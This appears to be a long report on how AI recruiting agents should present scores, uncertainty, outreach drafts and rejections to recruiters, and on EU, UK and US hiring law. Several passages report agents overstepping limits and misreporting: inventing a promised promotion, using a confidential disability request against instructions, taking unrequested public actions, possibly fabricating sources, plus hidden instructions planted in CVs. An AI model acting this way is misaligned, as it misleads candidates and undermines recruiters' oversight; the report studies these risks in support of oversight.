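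Recruiters can find errors more easily when they see a separate value for each criterion. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a system that shows recruiters values for up to eight criteria, such as skills and seniority, and scores a requirement like certification only if the vacancy mentions it. Its values matched 888 of the 927 that recruiters recorded, or 96%. However, the recruiters could see the system's values, so some may have copied them.

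### Calibration

A percentage can be a probability if the vendor has checked it against results. A system is calibrated if, of all the cases to which it gives a 90% chance, about 90% turn out to be true. (Recruiting products also use the word for other things. Greenhouse, for example, calls the recruiter's list of weighted criteria a "calibration".)

Suppose the agent estimates each applicant's chance of passing a practical SQL test, and the hospital tests 100 of them:

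| Agent's estimate | Applicants tested | Passed | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of applicants, is (40 × 20 + 40 × 10 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 12 points. The agent is overconfident when it is most certain. With only 40 people in the top row, the true pass rate could be from about 55% to 82%, but that whole range is below the agent's estimate of 90%. The recruiter should see "about 70% of applicants with this estimate passed" instead of the agent's figure.

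Good calibration isn't enough. If the agent gave each of the 100 applicants a 62% chance of passing, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated, since 62 of them passed, but useless for choosing between applicants.

The hospital can do this for an SQL test but can hardly do it for success in the job, because it hires only one analyst. Zhao and Wei warn against recording the other applicants' unknown outcomes as failures. A vendor could combine results from many employers, but if those employers tested only the applicants who scored well, the results would show little about the rest.

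### Ties, ranges and bands

A list numbered from 1 to 20 suggests that each person is better than the next. For the analyst in 12th place, the agent could add: "8th to 17th in ten runs with the CVs in different orders; on the shortlist every time." For the one in 20th place, it could add: "On the shortlist in six of ten runs." Ten runs are too few to give an exact percentage, since six out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 83%. But they are enough to show the recruiter that the candidate in 20th place could easily have missed the shortlist.

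The label should show what the agent varied, because reordering the CVs and rewording them test different kinds of instability. For rewording, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* includes automatic checks that the new wording keeps the facts. The range of 80% to 100% for the analyst in 12th place comes instead from a missing fact, so the recruiter can narrow it by asking for that fact, but not by running the agent more times.

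Sorting candidates into bands avoids some of the false precision of exact scores. Greenhouse, for example, sorts applicants into strong, good, partial and limited matches. Recruiters seem to agree more on broad differences than on exact scores. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, three experienced recruiters scored three résumés differently but ranked them in the same order. The résumés were meant to differ widely in strength, and their average scores were 76, 55 and 33, so this doesn't show that recruiters agree about similar candidates.

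Fixed bands still make small differences look large at their edges. If "strong" starts at 80%, candidates with 79% and 80% look different, while those with 80% and 99% look the same. The agent could instead group candidates whose ranges overlap. Suppose 14 analysts are clearly ahead and the next 12 are indistinguishable, with six places left. The recruiter needs to know about the tie to decide whether to read all 12 CVs, ask those candidates the same extra question, or draw six at random.

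The order within a band also matters, because recruiters may start at the top and stop when they have enough candidates. Greenhouse orders each band by application date, which is easy to understand but unrelated to ability. A random order that differs for each reviewer would be fairer to people who applied at a less favourable time.

### When the agent should decline to judge

Castleman and colleagues argue that models should prioritise abstaining in high-stakes decisions. The agent can abstain on one criterion, such as hospital experience, and still assess the others. How much an abstention matters depends on the criterion. Zhao and Wei point out that a missing phone number is not equivalent to a missing mandatory licence.

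Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system gives an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The hospital's shortlist has 20 people and five criteria, so there are 100 verdicts to make. Suppose ten would be wrong, and the agent marks the 20 verdicts it is least sure of as unknown. If six of the ten errors are among those 20, four remain among the other 80, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the agent's doubts are unrelated to its errors, the 20 will contain only about two errors, so the error rate will stay at about 10% and the recruiter will have 20 extra questions to answer.

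Roy's *CreateScore* shows that the second outcome is a risk. A small model judged 61 CVs on five criteria, and a separate probability model flagged the uncertain verdicts for a larger model to decide. The small model disagreed with the larger one on 16.2% of the flagged verdicts and 19.4% of the others, so the flags were no better than random selection. This is a good reason to test an uncertainty signal before showing it to recruiters, although the result may not hold for such signals in general, because the CVs were synthetic and the larger model was not always right. Zhao and Wei point to methods for measuring citation and abstention, but these come from work on long documents in general, and nobody has established how well they work in hiring.

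When an agent declines to score a candidate, an unclear display can hide that from the recruiter. Workday's older skills score shows either "Low" or "Unable to Score" when an application is not in English or contains too little skills data, so a recruiter who sees "Low" can't tell whether the candidate is weak or the software couldn't assess them. JobScore's *How are candidates matched to jobs?* describes a clearer display, with red for no match and grey for too little data. Greenhouse puts applicants it can't process, and those who opted out of AI review, in a group called "Needs manual review". That helps only if someone opens the group, so the shortlist should begin with a line such as "14 applicants not assessed".

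### Signals that need a separate notice

Some products use only what the employer and the candidate supplied. Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief* states that its tool compares the job description with an anonymised résumé and uses nothing else. Eightfold may also use career information from LinkedIn if the employer has connected the two systems. Outside information can be useful, but Zhao and Wei warn that an agent may combine two people's information or rely on an old page. The recruiter should see the outside source, its date, and how the agent matched it to the candidate. If outside information would lower a candidate's ranking, the candidate should have a chance to correct it first.

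A prediction that someone will accept the job is also different from evidence that they can do it. Bullhorn describes separate scores that give different views of a candidate's suitability, interest and activity, and Zhao and Wei model willingness and qualification separately. If an agent multiplies the two, a candidate with a 90% chance of being qualified and a 30% chance of being interested gets 0.27 and ranks below one with 60% for both, who gets 0.36. This may save an agency recruiter some unanswered messages, but the recruiter needs to see both numbers to know that candidates aren't ranked by ability alone. The hospital's 1,000 applicants have already shown interest by applying, so there is little reason to predict it.

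A career gap may matter if a requirement depends on recent practice. The agent should then report the relevant fact, such as "last mention of SQL: 2022", and leave the gap itself out of the score. The candidate may have been ill or caring for a child, and the recruiter can ask about current skills without asking about either.

The agent should also separate fact from guesswork when it suspects manipulation. It can show the recruiter the exact text of any hidden instructions in a CV, or both sets of dates if the CV and application form conflict. It should not label a CV "probably written by AI", because the recruiter can't check this and it isn't evidence of dishonesty, since many applicants use AI to describe experience they really have. Instead, the agent should suggest questions about the claims that matter.

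### Signals the agent should not use

If the agent lowered an analyst's rank because it inferred her ethnicity, it should remove that signal, run the ranking again, and tell the recruiter that the earlier list was wrong. Disclosing the signal would not correct the ranking, and may not even limit the signal's effect. Gaudeul and colleagues told professionals that their AI used gender and nationality, and the participants still followed it.

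Personality inferred from a CV or an online profile also belongs in this group. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of two commercial personality tools with 94 participants, in which the results changed substantially with the file format, the source of the text or the time of the test. A score that changes when a CV is saved in another format is not measuring the candidate's personality. Language models were more consistent in a study of assessment-centre transcripts, but their scores agreed only modestly with established measures. A personality test that an employer has validated for the job, and that candidates knowingly take, should be judged on its own evidence.

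Information found online about a candidate's health, religion or family circumstances should also stay out of the ranking, even if it is public and correct. A disabled applicant's request for an adjustment should go to whoever arranges the interview, without affecting the score. Banning signals might encourage vendors to hide them, whereas disclosure would at least expose them. An employer can guard against this by requiring the vendor to list every input and by testing whether the banned ones still affect the results.

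### How much to put on one screen

Showing five criteria for each of 20 candidates produces 100 rows. At ten seconds a row, checking them all would take the recruiter almost 17 minutes, which saves little time compared with the 20 minutes she would need to read the CVs. But a score alone isn't enough. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* argues that recruiters must also understand what a score means, what it doesn't mean, and how much weight it should carry.

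One compromise is a display in layers. For the analyst in 12th place, the first layer could be:

- **Position:** 8th to 17th in ten runs.
- **SQL:** "Wrote SQL queries for weekly stock reports" (2020–22).
- **Ask about:** current use of SQL; whether the patient survey work was for a hospital.
- **Conflict:** three months' notice, but the hospital wants a start by January.

A click would open the full table with the weights and the score. A third layer would hold the CV with the passages highlighted, any outside pages, and the model version. The first layer should show the passages for required criteria, because people use evidence more when it is already in front of them. It should also show any notice about outside data that affected the rank.

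This design is weak because some recruiters will never open the second layer, and some may not have one. In Workday's skills product, the details behind the score appear only if the employer configures the vacancy to show them. Zhao and Wei note that researchers still need to test how evidence-first screens affect recruiters' errors, not just whether recruiters like them. Until then, a vendor can at least count how often recruiters open each layer. If they open the table for only two candidates in 20, the vendor should judge the first layer as the whole disclosure for the other 18.

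## What should the recruiter see before the agent contacts anyone?

If the hospital's recruiter lets the agent write to candidates, its mistakes reach people outside the hospital, and she can't take back a message once it's sent. The agent also screens people out when it chooses whom to contact. Suppose it searches a professional network, finds 60 analysts who meet the criteria but haven't applied, and drafts messages to 25 of them. Most of the other 35 will never hear about the job.

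The agent may not learn when it has wrongly left a candidate out. Jobindex trained its recommender on candidates' responses to recruiters. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 71% of the 1.35 million people its recruiters contacted never responded. People who weren't contacted aren't in the data, so a system that learns from replies has no evidence that it should have contacted them.

### Unequal contact

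*Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms* (Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer messages from recruiters on the Swiss public employment service's platform, depending on their country of origin. The study tracked recruiters and controlled for everything relevant that they could see about each job seeker.

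*How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*, a summary by the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the work, reports how often recruiters clicked a button to see a candidate's contact details. The average gap in clicks for people of foreign origin was 6.5%. It was wider around noon and late in the day, when recruiters spent less time on each CV. Women were 7% less likely to get a click in male-dominated occupations, and men were 13% less likely in female-dominated ones.

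A contact rate 19% lower gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.81, which is still above the US warning level of 0.8, and the average gap gives about 0.94. The hospital couldn't detect gaps this small in 25 messages. The researchers had over three million decisions, made by Swiss recruiters working without AI in 2017. There seem to be no comparable figures for agents that choose the recipients themselves.

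According to LinkedIn figures reported in Fortune's *No one can clearly define an AI agent* (2025), candidates accepted 36% of messages when recruiters used Hiring Assistant, compared with 28% when recruiters found candidates manually. Better matches or more persuasive messages could explain the difference. But exaggerated promises could also raise the acceptance rate, and Zhao and Wei warn against judging outreach by replies alone.

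Wording may also affect groups differently. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in job advertisements. When the wording changed from inclusive to subtly exclusionary, interest fell by 1.60 points out of 10 for Black personas and 0.68 for White ones. Real job seekers may react differently, and the test used advertisements rather than personal messages.

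### One message, checked claim by claim

Suppose one of the 25 drafts is for an analyst called Maya:

> Hello Maya, I saw that you analyse patient surveys. Our hospital is looking for a data analyst, on site two days a week. You would move up to senior analyst within a year. Could we talk on Thursday?

The message is short and friendly, and a busy recruiter could easily approve it. She would be less likely to do so if the agent listed the source of each claim beside the draft:

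| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maya analyses patient surveys | Her public profile, updated March 2026 | Supported |
| The job is for a data analyst | Job brief | Supported |
| On site two days a week | The recruiter's answer to the agent's question | Supported |
| Senior analyst within a year | None; the nearest text in the brief is "opportunities for development" | Unsupported |

The agent has turned a vague phrase into a promise of promotion, and Maya might leave a secure job because of it. The recruiter can delete the sentence or ask the hiring manager whether it is true. If the other 24 drafts contain the same sentence, the recruiter should be able to remove it from all of them at once.

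Having a source for a detail doesn't make it suitable to include. "Now that your children are at school" doesn't belong in a message about a job, even if it comes from a public post. Zhao and Wei list sensitive inferences and misleading personalisation among the harms that a good reply rate can hide.

### Recipients, differences and follow-ups

The recruiter also needs to see all 25 recipients, why the agent chose each one, and why it left out the other 35. If it skipped 20 of them because they rarely reply to messages, she may want to write to them anyway.

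The recruiter can't easily compare 25 messages by reading them one after another. The agent could use the same wording for pay, hours, location and prospects in every message, vary only the personal opening, and list any exceptions. If it offered flexible hours to ten people but not the other 15, she would see that immediately. This also works when the hospital doesn't know the recipients' gender or ethnicity, which it usually won't for people who haven't applied.

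When the recruiter approves a first message, she may also be authorising several follow-ups. Findem, which sells sourcing software, describes a feature that automatically sends up to three follow-up emails and is on by default. With those settings, if she approves 25 first messages, the agent could send 100 emails in total. She should see the text and date of each follow-up and what would stop it, such as a reply or the hospital filling the post.

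The agent may also answer people who reply. According to HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent Hiring Assistant expands availability globally after first year* (2025), LinkedIn's agent can ask basic screening questions about competency, work authorisation and location while the recruiter is away. If Maya answers at midnight that she can't come in on Tuesdays, a hard filter could remove her before anyone at the hospital reads the conversation. The recruiter should know beforehand which answers would remove a candidate.

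### Do people catch bad actions on an approval screen?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests approval screens for AI agents that handle email, documents and purchasing. In its main example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks for permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

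The same thing could happen with a message to an applicant. The agent may have added a harmless-looking line such as "Our offices are step-free" after reading a confidential request for disability adjustments, which the hospital had told it not to use.

Eighty volunteers each saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
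|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen did better than the log, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points and its interval included zero.

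If five of the hospital's 25 drafts were bad, a recruiter working at these rates would let about three through with a short description and about one with the best screen. With the best screen, the recruiter would also block about three of the 20 good drafts instead of two, and spend 14 minutes instead of seven. Real recruiters might do worse than these volunteers, because they would see far fewer bad messages and might stop looking for them.

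The experiment also assumed that the screen's statements were correct. Hossain and colleagues built monitoring software that produces these statements from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the software caught 89% of violations. The hospital's table of sources needs to be based on a similar record. If the model that invented the promotion also fills in the "Source" column, it could invent a source.

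There is little research on recruiters approving AI-written messages, and the closest evidence comes from medicine. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, doctors seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and almost always had to edit the ones they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with AI drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying, and sent longer messages. A recruiter's messages are more alike than a doctor's, so they may need less editing. But if the hospital's recruiter sends hundreds of drafts without changing a word, somebody should check whether she reads them. Even a careful reader can miss errors. The human reviewer in Takano's experiment missed almost half of the plausible invented claims.

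### Each message, a batch, or automatic sending

Makers' documents describe all three arrangements. Users of LinkedIn's Hiring Pro review and edit each draft before sending it, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. Hiring managers can send up to five such messages per job, which is few enough to read each one properly.

Larger batches are common. LinkedIn Recruiter can draft individual messages for up to 25 people at once (Recruiting Headlines, *6 Best Practices for Using LinkedIn's AI-Assisted Messages*, 2024), and Jobindex recruiters usually contact everyone on their list together at the end of a session. If one message in 25 contains a false personal detail and the recruiter opens five at random, she has a one in five chance of finding it. Batch approval is therefore safer when the messages differ by only a line or two and she can see all those lines together.

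Other products separate approval from the message itself. In HeroHunt's guide *How does LinkedIn outreach automation work?*, the recruiter approves a candidate, and the software then personalises and sends the messages. Juicebox's *Getting Started* says its agents contact people only with a message sequence that the user has created and reviewed. The user can instead have the agents shortlist candidates for approval before any outreach. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that recruiters must also approve Juicebox's drafted responses once a candidate has engaged. An older Juicebox guide describes an automatic mode that starts emailing or shortlisting people within ten minutes.

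Noota's recruiting software has an optional autopilot that can treat a candidate who matches the criteria as approved, and approval can launch the messages. A log would then show an approval before every message, even though no person gave one. The hospital's log should record who approved each message and what they saw. None of these documents shows how many recruiters choose each setting.

One experiment found that rules set in advance gave weaker protection than expected, which is a reason for caution about letting the agent send messages automatically within limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

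| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules the person set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Some of those approvals were sensible. For example, almost everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But people with rules also approved the public post 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people who decided on every action. The study doesn't establish why. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the groups were not fully randomised.

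Rules such as "never mention promotion" or "no more than two follow-ups" are useful to the hospital because they settle a question in advance, while a rule like "ask me about pay" only produces another approval request.

Frequent approval requests can wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the action would do. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often approval fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), about software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. The hospital therefore shouldn't switch to automatic sending just because its recruiter has approved the last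 200 messages.

The same paper recommends stronger confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. By that standard, the recruiter should approve each message that mentions pay or prospects, and could approve the rest in batches. The agent could safely send an acknowledgement with fixed wording without approval. Approval should cover only the text and recipients the recruiter saw, so if the agent adds five people overnight, it has to ask again. Some companies have already become more cautious. Zhao and Wei report that Indeed paused a feature that applied for jobs on job seekers' behalf and kept the version in which job seekers review each draft first.

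### Rejection messages

Software can reject an application that nobody has read. Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions* describes software that rejects applicants based on their answers on a form, "without any manual review". In JOIN, another recruiting product, automatic rejection turns on after an employer has been inactive for 90 days. By default, it rejects candidates still in screening three weeks later. The employer gets an email about the change and can cancel pending rejections, but an employer that has ignored its account for three months may well miss the email.

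After voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager trained to review every score only glances at candidates marked "red" before rejecting them. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a low score may get them rejected before a recruiter can review their application.

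Before the hospital rejects the 980 applicants who aren't on the shortlist, its recruiter could see this summary:

- **Rejected by a filter:** 300, of whom a person has read 30.
- **Rejected by rank:** 680, of whom a person has read none.
- **Message:** "After careful consideration of your application, we have decided not to proceed."

For 950 of these people, "careful consideration" has no more support than Maya's promotion. The hospital could read more applications or change the sentence. It may be tempted to keep the sentence as it is, because applicants seem to care who made the decision. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which applicants had a higher opinion of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

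The hospital should hold all 980 rejection messages until the recruiter has finished checking the filters by sampling the applications they removed. Otherwise, the agent will reject the ten analysts whom the SQL rule wrongly removed before she has a chance to find the mistake. Personio's *Frequently asked questions on automated screening* explains that a recruiter can cancel a scheduled rejection email, but once it has gone out, she has to clear things up with the candidate by email or phone.

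## What does the law require employers and recruiters to be told?

Most laws on AI in hiring require the employer to inform candidates, and some also require the vendor to inform the employer. None of the laws described here specifies what the hospital's recruiter must see when she opens the shortlist, although EU and Colorado law come fairly close. The law covers what the vendor must tell the employer in much more detail than what the employer must tell the recruiter.

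### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. These include AI intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. According to the Act's preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

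Systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format, can be exempt. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their performance at work. An agent that scores the hospital's applicants is profiling them, so its vendor can't avoid the rules by describing the score as advice.

The Act calls the vendor the provider and the employer or agency the deployer. Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover, among other things:

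- the system's intended purpose and measured accuracy
- known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or put people's rights at risk
- performance for particular groups, where appropriate
- any features that help explain an output
- the measures for human oversight
- how to collect and interpret the system's logs

This would help the hospital choose a product, but the vendor could put everything on the list in a PDF that the recruiter never opens.

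Article 14 applies more directly to what appears on the recruiter's screen because it covers the system's design, including its interface. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", which gives vendors a lot of discretion.

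Experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues and by Kalff and Simbeck showed that neither a general warning nor an added explanation guarantees that recruiters will have these abilities. Article 14 requires that people can in fact oversee the system, so a vendor that never tests its screen on recruiters has little evidence that it complies.

Article 14 is less clear on whether the agent must show whom it rejected. The hospital could argue that its recruiter can't detect an anomaly in the SQL filter if she sees only the 20 people who passed it. A vendor could reply that the Article doesn't mention rejected candidates, and that the recruiter can override every recommendation she receives. The hospital's reading fits the purpose of the Article better, but neither side can point to a detailed rule. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that a standards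 committee is still working on how providers can comply. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to meet the Act.

Under Article 26, the hospital, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. It doesn't have to give the recruiter the instructions, though it would be hard to train her properly without them. Article 27 also requires a public hospital to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and to describe how people will oversee it.

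Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a rejected candidate the right to an explanation if the decision relied on the system's output and significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. If the recruiter saw only a score, the employer will have to get the rest of this information from the vendor after the candidate complains.

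### When the EU rules start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III, including employment. The right to an explanation is of little use to candidates before then, because it covers only high-risk systems.

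The wait could be longer for existing products, because systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Vendors of recruiting agents replace the underlying model fairly often, and nobody has settled whether that counts as a significant change.

Two duties already apply. Employers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI, a requirement that the Omnibus changed slightly but kept. This is the only part of the Act now in force aimed at the recruiter's understanding, and the employer decides what she learns. Providers must also make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is AI, unless this is obvious. For example, if the agent answers Maya's reply about the hospital's job, Maya should know that she is writing to an AI.

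### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the candidate explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the candidate can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The employer must also give the candidate meaningful information about the logic involved.

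In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, and a bank that had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost every instance. The ruling weakens employers' common assumption that Article 22 doesn't apply to them because a recruiter makes the final decision.

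The court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The hospital's recruiter is in a similar position to the bank when a candidate asks why they ranked 400th.

The ruling concerned credit, so how far it applies to hiring is uncertain. It applies most easily to the 680 applicants whom the hospital rejected by rank without reading their CVs, because the agent's ranking decided the outcome. It applies less clearly to the 20 shortlisted applicants if the recruiter reads their CVs and sometimes disagrees with the agent. SCHUFA also calculated scores on its own account, whereas a recruiting vendor often processes applications on the employer's behalf, which would leave the employer with most of the duties.

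In February 2025, the same court explained what "meaningful information about the logic" involves, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The person is entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Giving them a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a what-if explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result, could be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right.

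The word "actually" matters for agents built on language models because their written justifications may not describe the procedure the agent used. To answer a candidate reliably, the hospital would need a record of the scoring rule or a rerun of the ranking with the relevant detail changed.

### Human involvement in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Employers that provide the safeguards can now reject people automatically.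 The old restrictions still cover decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

The safeguards include telling candidates about automated decisions, letting them contest a decision, and letting them ask a person to review it. They apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The ICO considers involvement meaningful if a person has real influence over the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A person who simply applies the system's result isn't meaningfully involved, even if they click the button.

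The ICO first examined the makers of recruitment tools, auditing several providers in 2024 and making almost 300 recommendations. Some tools inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, and some collected far more personal data than they needed. The ICO also warned that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions, although many providers hadn't designed or marketed the scores for that.

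The ICO's 2026 report on employers, *Recruitment rewired*, found that this was probably happening. Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates themselves. But they could not consistently show the ICO how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates.

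One vacancy can therefore produce both kinds of decision. If the hospital's recruiter weighs the CVs, scores and other evidence for the 20 people on the shortlist, there is meaningful human involvement in those decisions, but not in the 680 rejections by rank. The ICO also says that experts who helped to design the scoring don't count as human involvement, because they did their work long before anyone applied. The hospital can either have someone properly consider each of the 680 candidates or give them the safeguards for automated decisions. It will probably choose the safeguards unless it has a day or more for someone to read the applications.

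The ICO's *Key findings* treats "kill questions" differently. These hard filters are yes-or-no questions on matters such as the right to work or a required qualification. The ICO doesn't consider the outcome a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything about the candidate. If the hospital's form asked "Do you know SQL?" and rejected everyone who answered "no", the safeguards for automated decisions would not apply.

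The hospital's agent, by contrast, read 160 CVs, found no mention of SQL and concluded that the candidates didn't meet the requirement. By the ICO's reasoning, this looks more like a decision because it involves analysing the candidates' information. The distinction is odd in practice, because the rule against career breaks could exclude just as many good analysts whether a form or a language model applies it. Discrimination law applies in either case.

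The employers in the ICO's study often gave candidates only general information about the tools, or a link to another company's privacy policy. Many hadn't fully checked their results for bias, and some hadn't completed an impact assessment, which sets out the risks of an organisation's data use. These employers volunteered to talk, so others may do worse. The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions alongside the report in March 2026 and promised separate guidance on recruitment. It also expects developers to review how they design and market their tools, which may involve producing new advice for customers. That is a reasonable way to improve the screen recruiters see, but the ICO doesn't specify what that screen should show.

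### New York City's bias audits

New York City was early to regulate AI hiring tools and began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

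The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, and no ratio counts as failing. An auditor can combine data from several employers, so the hospital's recruiter won't learn from the published summary which rule to check in her own search.

The law covers a narrow set of uses. Under the city's rules, it applies to a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score less weight, and outsiders can't easily check. The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so they don't protect the 60 analysts the agent found on a professional network.

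Compliance seems to be low. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, or may have concluded that theirs were exempt, and an outsider can't tell these cases from violations.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A system that depends on complaints is unlikely to work when candidates don't know that software rejected them.

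### Illinois and California

Two Illinois laws regulate employers' use of AI in hiring, but neither covers what the recruiter sees. An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in recruitment or hiring, even unintentionally, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. It also requires them to give notice when they use AI in recruitment or hiring. An older law requires employers to explain how AI will assess a video interview and to get the applicant's consent.

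California has two sets of rules. The first, its civil rights regulations, took effect in October 2025 and confirms that discrimination law covers automated hiring systems. These regulations require employers to keep the related data for four years, and make evidence of bias testing relevant in discrimination claims. They therefore give employers a reason to test their agents, but don't require them to show recruiters the results.

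The second set comes from the state's privacy agency. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make hiring decisions must explain its purpose and how it works before using it. They must also give people access to information about how it reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the rules apply only to businesses covered by the underlying privacy law. That law mainly covers larger for-profit companies, so a public or charitable hospital would generally be outside it.

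These rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter doesn't know whether "92% match" is a probability or a weighted total, the employer will struggle to show that she knows how to interpret the output.

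The UK and California thus give employers a similar, indirect incentive to show recruiters a better screen. If the recruiter understands the output and really decides, the employer avoids the duties that come with automated decisions. But an employer can also claim the exemption without improving the screen, as the ICO found.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency and consumer rights. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts many health-care organisations from most of its duties, but not when they are hiring, so the hospital would be covered if it were in Colorado.

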